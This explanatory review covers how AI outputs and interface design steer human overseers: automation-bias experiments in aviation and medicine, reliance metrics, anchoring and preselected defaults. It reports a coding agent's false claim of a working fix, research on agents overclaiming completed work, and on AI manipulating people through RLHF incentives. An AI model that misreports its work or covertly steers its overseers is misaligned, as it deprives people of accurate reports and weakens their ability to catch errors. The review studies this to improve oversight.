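# How AI Systems Steer the People Who Oversee Them

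## What it means for a system to steer its overseer

People who check the work of AI systems usually see it through a display, such as a suggested answer, a summary, a confidence figure, an explanation or a request for permission. The display can change what they accept, often without their noticing. Psychologists have studied this effect, mostly as "automation bias", since automated aids entered cockpits and hospitals. It now matters to AI safety because human checking is a common safeguard against errors by AI agents (programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own), and because developers use people's judgments of AI output to train models.

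*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a typical case. A developer kept getting errors about missing database tables and asked a coding agent to repair the setup. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the developer objected, and the code turned out to discard every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The developer discovered that the agent's claim was false only by restarting the server, a check that did not depend on the report. For many tasks, the report is all that anyone reads before accepting the work. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports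 they sampled.

### Overseers and their errors

The developer here is an overseer, meaning someone who checks, rates, approves or corrects what an AI system produces or does. Few overseers have that as a job title. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents ask their own users for approval as they run, so the person supervising is often the person who wants the task finished. Overseers' ability to catch errors also depends on what they are shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command. For Mitchell and colleagues, keeping a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it.

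Hidden steering is a change in the overseer's judgment that comes from how the system presents its work, and that the overseer underestimates or does not notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people miss such changes. Its 36 participants oversaw a coding agent, and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several recalled recognizing a lapse only later, when something went visibly wrong. Others knew they were skimming, and one called it a problem of discipline more than awareness. Deliberately skimming low-stakes work also lets errors through, but it is not hidden steering.

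Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a developer closes a ticket because the agent reported a fix that does not work. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a reviewer overlooks a security hole that the agent's list of risks leaves out. Omissions may be harder to guard against because the screen shows nothing to disagree with.

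Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes this bias into account. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override the output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on it. But awareness of a general tendency offers little protection if overseers cannot tell which of their approvals it affected.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. The definition of over-reliance includes a comparison with how people do the same task without the system, because some would have made the same mistake alone, and the system did not steer them into it. Both terms refer to behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance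 from trust for this reason, since a person can distrust a system and still follow it to save time.

### Accident, design and training pressure

Some steering is accidental and comes from habits of wording that a language model picks up from its training text. The model can state a fabrication as fluently as a fact. Ibrahim and colleagues list confident tone, structured answers and citations among the features that lead users to mistake polish for reliability. A confident tone can have this effect even if nobody chose it to win approvals.

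Other steering comes from design. A product team decides which option the screen preselects, whether the evidence sits beside the answer or behind a link, and whether a confidence figure appears at all. The team may only want to save users a few clicks, but these choices matter even when the underlying system stays the same. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that a fact-checking assistant led to over-reliance when it displayed its labels, explanations and confidence, but not when it displayed only search results and quoted evidence.

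Training pressure arises when developers use the overseer's reactions to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that get high ratings from human evaluators or from a second model that predicts those ratings. If ending with a reassuring sentence raises the ratings of both good and bad work, training will tend to make such endings more common.

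An overseer looking at the screen cannot tell whether a given sentence came from the interface's design, the model's habits of wording, or training pressure. Experimenters can isolate the effect of design by varying the display while keeping the model fixed, and the effect of training pressure by comparing versions of one model from before and after training on human ratings. How hard the problem is to fix depends on its cause. A team can change a default in an afternoon, and an instruction to the model may be enough to fix a habit of wording. Training pressure is harder to correct, because a developer who removes one persuasive phrase leaves in place the reward that favored it, and further training may produce another.

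### Why steering needs no intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how a system could come to manipulate people without its designers intending it. The paper describes manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

On this account, a system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases the reward it receives during training. In a causal diagram, the incentive appears as a path from the system's action to its reward through some state of the human. When a model learns from ratings, for example, its output affects what the evaluator believes about the work, and that belief affects the rating. An incentive does not guarantee the behavior, since training may be too brief or the data too limited for the system to find it. The behavior can also appear without the incentive, as when a model imitates manipulative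 passages in its training text.

Intent is the most contested axis. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. They see no consensus on how to measure intent. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. On this view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. For harm, they discuss a counterfactual test, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it.

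*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the system hides from the user. Hidden steering is a broader category because it must be covert but need not be intentional. For example, a page layout has no objectives, but it can steer an overseer by pushing the source links off the screen. Hidden steering does not require falsehood either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Similarly, a report that truthfully lists twenty passing tests can leave the false impression that one of them covered the fault.

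Carroll and colleagues themselves object that a definition without intent covers too much, including one-off accidents. This is a serious problem for defining manipulation, because the word carries blame. It matters less for oversight, where the immediate question is whether the check works, and a mistaken approval lets the same fault through whatever caused it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) also identifies false claims of completed work without inferring intent, by comparing an agent's final response with the transcript of its actions. Intent becomes important again when someone has to predict how a system will respond to a countermeasure, because a system that plans around its overseer may adapt to a new display, while one that misled its overseer through an accident of wording will not.

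### Telling help from steering

An overseer should change their mind when an agent shows the line in the log where the program failed, or when an assistant finds a document that contradicts a claim. The system is helping if the change follows the quality of the work, and steering if it doesn't. A confident tone can steer because it can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones, whereas good evidence moves them toward the right ones.

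Experimenters need many judgments, not just one, to tell which of these happened, and they must know the correct answer to each item. They split the items by whether the AI was right, then compare assisted with unassisted accuracy in each group.

Suppose overseers answer 200 yes-or-no questions, and an AI system is right on 150 of them and wrong on the other 50. Working alone, the overseers get 70% right in both groups. With the system's help, they get 90% right where it is right and 40% right where it is wrong.

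| Items | People alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (150) | 105 correct (70%) | 135 correct (90%) |
| AI wrong (50) | 35 correct (70%) | 20 correct (40%) |
| All (200) | 140 correct (70%) | 155 correct (77.5%) |

The system raises overall accuracy (bottom row) from 70% to 77.5%, which also beats the 75% that people would score by copying the AI every time. But the share of the AI's errors that people catch falls from 70% to 40%. With help, people get 30 more items right in the large group and 15 fewer in the small one, so the total improves.

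Assisted accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right on a share *q* of the items and people's behavior stays the same, assisted accuracy is 0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.5*q*. That is better than working alone whenever *q* is above 0.6. If the AI is right 95% of the time, assisted accuracy is 87.5%, but the overseers still miss 60% of the AI's errors. An organization that tracks only overall accuracy would conclude that its oversight improved with each better model, even though its overseers had become no better at catching mistakes.

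In the same figures, help makes people readier to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it is right. Alone, people give the AI's answer on 70% of the items where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. With help, they give it on 90% and 60%, a rise of 20 points on the right answers and 30 on the wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. It measures the ability with a score called *d′*, calculated by converting each of the two rates to a position on the normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. Here *d′* is about 1.05 without help and 1.03 with it.

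Real experiments have produced the same pattern. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found that students in a simulated flight task responded correctly to more events overall with an automated monitor than without one (88.67 against 83.68 out of 100), but missed far more of the six events that the monitor failed to flag (2.44 against 0.18). In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Looking separately at cases where the advice was wrong can also make a good overall result less impressive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily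 be due to chance. An override rate alone does not measure steering, because it does not show how many of those items people would have got wrong without the advice.

### Two ratios for individual decisions

Comparing groups shows that a display shifted people's answers on average, without showing which people changed their minds. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a procedure that does. Each participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. From these records the researchers compute two ratios:

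- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Under-reliance is the amount by which RAIR falls short of 100%, and over-reliance is the same shortfall in RSR. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because it is then impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

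If the 70% scores in the 200-item example are for people's own first answers, people start out wrong on 45 of the items where the AI is right, and right on 35 of the items where it is wrong. If they also never abandon an answer that the AI shares, they correct 30 of the 45 wrong answers, a RAIR of 67%, and keep 20 of the 35 right answers despite bad advice, an RSR of 57%.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, under-reliance was the larger problem. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the selected reviews. When they saw only the advice, their RAIR was 29.6% and their RSR was 71.9%, so they rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR to 38.9% and left RSR at 69.5%, not reliably different from before. Researchers therefore need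 to test for over-reliance in each task and display, and measuring only over-reliance here would have missed the more frequent error.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. The 200-item example meets this standard, with joint accuracy of 77.5% against 75% for the AI and 70% for the person, even though 30 of the AI's 50 errors still get through. The standard makes sense for an adviser meant to raise average accuracy. An overseer's job is to catch errors, so RSR, or the catch rate in the AI-wrong group, is more informative. However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds limited research on whether they are valid across domains.

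Jain and colleagues note from earlier work that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance, so an RSR measured with the two-answer procedure may make the display look better than it is. The procedure also assumes that overseers form a judgment before they see the advice, and many never do. The developer with the missing tables read that the change "ensures tables exist" before forming any opinion of the new code. To find out how such a report affects judgment, an experimenter needs a second group who check the same work without it.

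## Automation-bias studies in aviation, medicine and other fields

In the early 1990s, researchers began using flight simulators to compare people with and without an automated aid. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. So about a quarter of pilots would probably have erred anyway, and the automated checklist accounts for the other 50 percentage points.

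Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, then tested pilots of computerized cockpits for both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one event from simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five indicators of a real engine fire besides the alert display. When the display falsely indicated a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine despite the reminder. Afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

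In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simpler task that let them count errors. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. The experimenters warned this half that the monitor could be wrong, and told both groups that the instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six more.

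Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the monitor's wrong directions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. One student followed none of the six wrong directions, and 23% followed all of them.

Skitka's report for NASA shows how the monitor could do this and still raise the overall score. On the 88 events that the monitor announced correctly, students averaged 83.0 correct responses with it and 71.9 without it. On the other 12 events, they averaged 5.6 with it and 11.8 without it. Students with the monitor gained about eleven correct responses on the first set and lost about six on the second. If students behaved the same way with a monitor that was right on about 80% of events instead of 88%, the two groups would score about the same. In practice, people would probably rely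 less on a monitor that failed that often.

In a follow-up experiment, 144 students did a similar task with the monitor, alone or in pairs. Pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every direction made no difference, and neither did telling students they must check each one. Only a lesson on omission and commission errors helped. It lowered the average number of wrong directions students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it did not reduce omissions. The lesson gave students a reason to doubt the directions they saw, but when the monitor missed an event, there was no direction to doubt.

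### Radiologists and physicians

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. They kept the first ten correct to build credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

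*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. They judged every scan both with and without an AI, which had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm on some of the scans.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
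|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Falsely marked scans rated unremarkable, without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Falsely marked scans rated unremarkable, with AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare bad advice with good advice, so they don't measure the damage done by bad advice, although they are often quoted that way. Without any suggestion, the radiologists might have graded fewer than 80% of the images correctly, and the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. The experiment shows that suggestions strongly influenced experts, but not how many errors they would have made alone. The aneurysm experiment also tested readers without the AI. The false marks had a large effect on inexperienced readers and none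 on very experienced ones, though each group supplied only 30 ratings with the AI and 30 without.

Breast-imaging trainees showed a similar difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while accuracy stayed about the same for advanced residents, who had completed a dedicated breast-imaging rotation.

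Expertise helped less in the mammography experiment, where even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right after a wrong suggestion. The effort of checking may explain the difference. An expert can inspect and dismiss a mark on one spot of a scan in seconds, whereas a BI-RADS grade rates the whole image, so checking it means grading the image again. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that it remains untested. In aviation, Jovchevski and colleagues cite Mosier's finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omissions than inexperienced ones. People who have long used a dependable aid may learn to stop watching for problems, even as they get better at recognizing them.

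Omissions also occur in medicine. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell by nearly half, from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a reader would normally meet, but the readers' own unaided performance is still the right comparison.

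A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six fictional cases and let them consult written diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

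Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The faulty advice therefore probably affected the physicians who read it more than the average suggests. Again, though, nobody worked without AI, so part of the gap comes from losing good advice on three cases, not from receiving bad advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. A separate simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, summarized in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did find that wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the baseline.

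### Trust, shortcuts, attention and effort

These experiments provide stronger evidence that people follow bad advice than of why they do. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce the same error and the usual remedies of training and new procedures address only some of them.

One explanation is misplaced trust, in which people follow the aid because they think it is more reliable than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. They also describe a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Participants saw another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate, then received advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely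 to cooperate, 6% of a control group chose to cooperate anyway, compared with 44% of those who received "AI" advice to cooperate. The "expert" advice had no significant effect.

Other results fit this explanation less well. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Students in the flight task thought that about 82% of their monitor's directions were right, when 94% were, yet they still followed two-thirds of the wrong ones. Trust did seem to matter to some of them, because students who believed that the monitor improved their accuracy made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59). But they reported this belief after the task, when they may have been justifying what they had already done.

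A second possibility is that people use the aid as a shortcut and don't look at the other evidence. Skitka tested this in three scenario experiments that gave participants the evidence directly. A total of 200 students read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant in which the computer and the gauges disagreed, and were told how often each was right. If people discount gauges in favor of computers, the students should have sided with the computer. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their choices averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft scenario, they mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that students in the flight task followed wrong directions because they didn't check the gauges, rather than because they checked and disbelieved them.

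When 120 final-year medical students used electronic prescribing software with faulty alerts, they made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the fault, according to Jovchevski and colleagues.

However, the scenarios included a printed statement that one source was right 80% of the time and the other 90%, so students didn't have to estimate reliability themselves. Few overseers get such figures. In the car and nuclear scenarios, students also tended to follow whichever source recommended action. That preference may have inflated commission errors in the flight task, where the wrong directions were usually to press a button when no response was needed.

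Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes automation bias to divided attention. It links the bias with complacency, a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough to notice its faults. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

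The flight task partly tests whether the monitor let students shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick. That shift should have improved their tracking, but tracking did not improve reliably, and students with the monitor reported just as much effort as those without it. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. They describe another experiment, in which Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. Time pressure did not make the experts defer to bad AI estimates more often, but it led to larger errors when they did defer. Competing demands seem to worsen automation bias but do not seem necessary for it.

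People may also skip checks because checking is not worth the effort. Suppose the aid is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches an error with probability *d*, an uncaught error does harm *L*, and a check takes effort *c*, with harm and effort measured on the same scale. Checking is then worthwhile only if *pdL* is greater than *c*. For a student in a simulator, *p* was 0.06 for each direction and *L* was close to zero, so following the monitor may have been a sensible way to get through the session. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions and had little reason to expect that 30% of the rest would be wrong.

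The same inequality implies that people will check less as AI systems improve, because a lower *p* makes each check less valuable. An overseer's choice can also be sensible for the overseer but bad for others, because the overseer bears *c* while a patient or customer often bears *L*. Professional incentives can widen that gap. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of tools that predict reoffending, yet preferred to use them because the tools reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since it involves no misplaced trust.

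The pilots' behavior is hard to explain as an attempt to save effort. Looking at the other fire indicators would have taken little effort compared with the seriousness of losing an engine, although no one's life was at risk in the simulator.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the mechanism depends on how hard it is to reach the contradicting evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), as discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues, found only a weak link between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions. In earlier experiments where all the data was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted whether people followed the computer. So shortcuts seem to matter most when people have to look for the evidence, while trust seems to matter most when the evidence is already in front of them.

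### Deferring against the evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following an automated cue, or its absence, without consulting accessible evidence against it. Strong automation bias is following the cue even after attending to that evidence. Evidence is accessible only if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognize the contradiction with reasonable effort. An analyst who has a few seconds for each decision and no time to verify anything is therefore not biased in either sense.

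The medical students who looked up too little are an example of the weak form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the pathologists as an example of the strong form. The pathologists dropped their own assessment in favor of the AI's in 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates. This improved the result in 29 cases and overturned a correct assessment in 38, or 7% of all estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War and killed three crew members. Its operators accepted the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

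Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak and strong automation bias are wrong for different reasons. Weak bias is a kind of negligence, because someone responsible for others failed to take due care. Strong bias is a problem even when a person looked carefully, because they then set aside their own judgment. They argue that doing this habitually weakens people's sense of themselves as legitimate decision-makers and breaches the duty to exercise judgment that comes with high-stakes roles. They accept that deferring can be right when a system reliably outperforms people on something people cannot verify.

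What looks like strong bias may be good sense. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and knows that the AI is usually accurate has a reason to switch to its answer. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is well calibrated depends on what the system can actually do, not on how confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer assesses an applicant with irregular but legitimate income. The officer leans toward approval without much confidence and knows that the AI's training data underrepresent such applicants. If the officer still defers to the AI's high-risk label because the system is usually right, they consider the decision biased.

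The example works because the officer knows of a specific fault that affects this case. Nothing in the account of the pathologists suggests that they had similar grounds for doubt. The pathologists' switches count as bias only when the outcome was bad, so the same choice, made for the same reason, is good reliance in 29 cases and bias in 38. A fairer test would be whether switching helped overall. It did slightly more harm than good, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance. Some of what the literature reports as automation bias may therefore be reasonable deference that went wrong by chance, although an overseer who always defers, however reasonably, catches none of the AI's errors.

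### Ignored advice and the performance of pairs

People also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. According to Sánchez, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it would have done much better by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that some wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not measure either.

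Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Very experienced radiologists may therefore resist wrong suggestions partly because they resist suggestions in general. The mammography experiment had no unaided readings, so its results cannot show whether their resistance came from skill or general skepticism.

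AI assistance has produced clear gains in routine screening despite both kinds of error. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. Most AI suggestions in real screening are right, unlike those in the laboratory. The trial measured overall results, not the share of AI errors that the radiologists caught.

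Over time, habitual AI assistance may erode the skill that an overseer needs when the assistance fails. Sánchez also reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

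How well human-AI pairs appear to perform depends on what they are compared with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and pairs did relatively better at creating content. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in Medical Economics, also found that physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

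Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but tended to be less accurate than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people. Someone who is better at a task is probably also better at recognizing when the AI is wrong. If average accuracy is all that matters, the case for a human check weakens as AI systems become better than the people checking them.

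## Order of display, preselected answers and approval prompts

Most of the experiments in aviation and medicine added advice, removed it or made it wrong. A designer can also change what people accept without changing the advice, by altering the layout. Advice that appears first tends to become an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgments toward it. Accepting a preselected answer takes no effort, while rejecting it takes at least a click and usually some thought. When approval requests appear dozens of times a day, almost always for something harmless, people learn to press the button before they have read the text.

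### Advice before or after one's own judgment

Anchoring starts when someone who hasn't formed an opinion reads a verdict and adopts it as a provisional answer. They then notice evidence that fits the answer more readily than evidence that doesn't. If something seems off, they adjust the answer, but they tend to stop once it looks plausible, so they end up closer to the verdict than they would have on their own.

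Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether the position of an AI summary changes its influence. Their 278 subjects were shoppers, not overseers, who imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product they read the seller's description, then an AI summary of Amazon's customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. After each step they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers edited every summary into a favorable and an unfavorable version covering the same features, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

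A summary moved people's ratings of the product by about 0.89 points in its direction when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.39 points when it came after them. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either position, and when the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Unfavorable summaries had more effect than favorable ones, especially when they came first.

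Part of this is sensible, because someone who has just read the reviews has less to learn from a summary of them. But a person who simply weighed both sources would reach the same opinion in either order. Here the reviews had the same influence in both positions, while the summary had more influence when it came first. Final ratings must therefore have ended up closer to the summary when people read it first, although everyone had read the same kinds of material.

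Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each was. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary when the summary had moved their rating more. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries, which would make that influence a form of hidden steering.

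That conclusion is tentative, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and "helpful" doesn't mean quite the same as "influential". Participants also ranked the reviews higher 84% of the time, and they were wrong about a third of the time whichever source they ranked higher, so most of their mistakes were bound to favor the reviews. They seem to have been about equally poor at recognizing the influence of each source, and to have given the summary too little credit because they generally preferred human reviews.

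The experiment cannot show over-reliance, because shoppers have no duty to catch errors and their ratings have no correct answer. But overseers often face a similar layout. A coding agent's report usually appears before the code it describes, and it may omit the change that matters. An overseer who reads the report and then opens the files is like the shoppers who saw the summary first. An overseer who reads only the report does not see the code that could correct it.

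Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar comparison with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw an AI system's estimates alongside each image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the estimates and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its estimates from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance.

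A second comparison is more convincing. The software showed a red triangle beside any finding that the AI rated at 60% confidence or higher. The AI's confidence was nearly the same for findings just below and just above that threshold, but only those above it had the triangle.

| AI confidence in the finding | Reported when AI shown from the start | Reported when AI shown after own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
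| 55–59%, no red triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, red triangle | 48% | 40% |

The triangular mark made radiologists much more likely to report a finding, and the increase was larger for those who saw it before forming a view. Both groups could also read the confidence figure, so the mark added almost no information. The order of display mattered mostly for less serious findings and made little difference for those that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined the urgent findings more closely whatever the screen showed.

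Fogliato and colleagues also looked at the findings that experts were least likely to disagree about. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its advice from the start were correct 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the idea that early advice makes people agree with the AI more without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

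People who judge first also have an anchor, which is their own answer. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. That may have been too few, because the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). Asking for a first judgment may therefore help an overseer whose job is to catch the system's errors but hinder one who mainly needs its advice. Judging first reduced over-reliance in some earlier studies, but Fogliato and colleagues cite one with laypeople that found no anchoring.

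First impressions of a system's reliability may influence people less than an anchor on a single answer does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven figures. The result is encouraging, but ten figures is a short trial of a system that someone might use every day for a year.

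### Preselected answers

The radiologists' form opened with all 33 findings set to "no", so a radiologist who changed nothing would have reported a healthy dog. Fogliato and colleagues did not vary this setting, so its effect on the diagnoses is unknown, but researchers in other fields have studied preselection at length.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt out of a preselected option with people who had to opt in to it. Preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. For yes-or-no choices, it raised the share of people who ended up with the option by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed none, and two showed the reverse.

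People may keep a default because switching takes effort, because the default looks like a recommendation from whoever designed the form, or because it looks like the status quo and changing it feels like giving something up. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score every study on these three explanations. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of switching did not predict the size of the effect, but few of the studies made switching hard, so a relationship would have been difficult to detect.

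An overseer who finds "approve" preselected may assume, probably correctly, that the tool's builders expect most items to pass. If this implied recommendation matters more than the saved click, making "reject" as easy to press as "approve" will only partly correct the bias toward approval.

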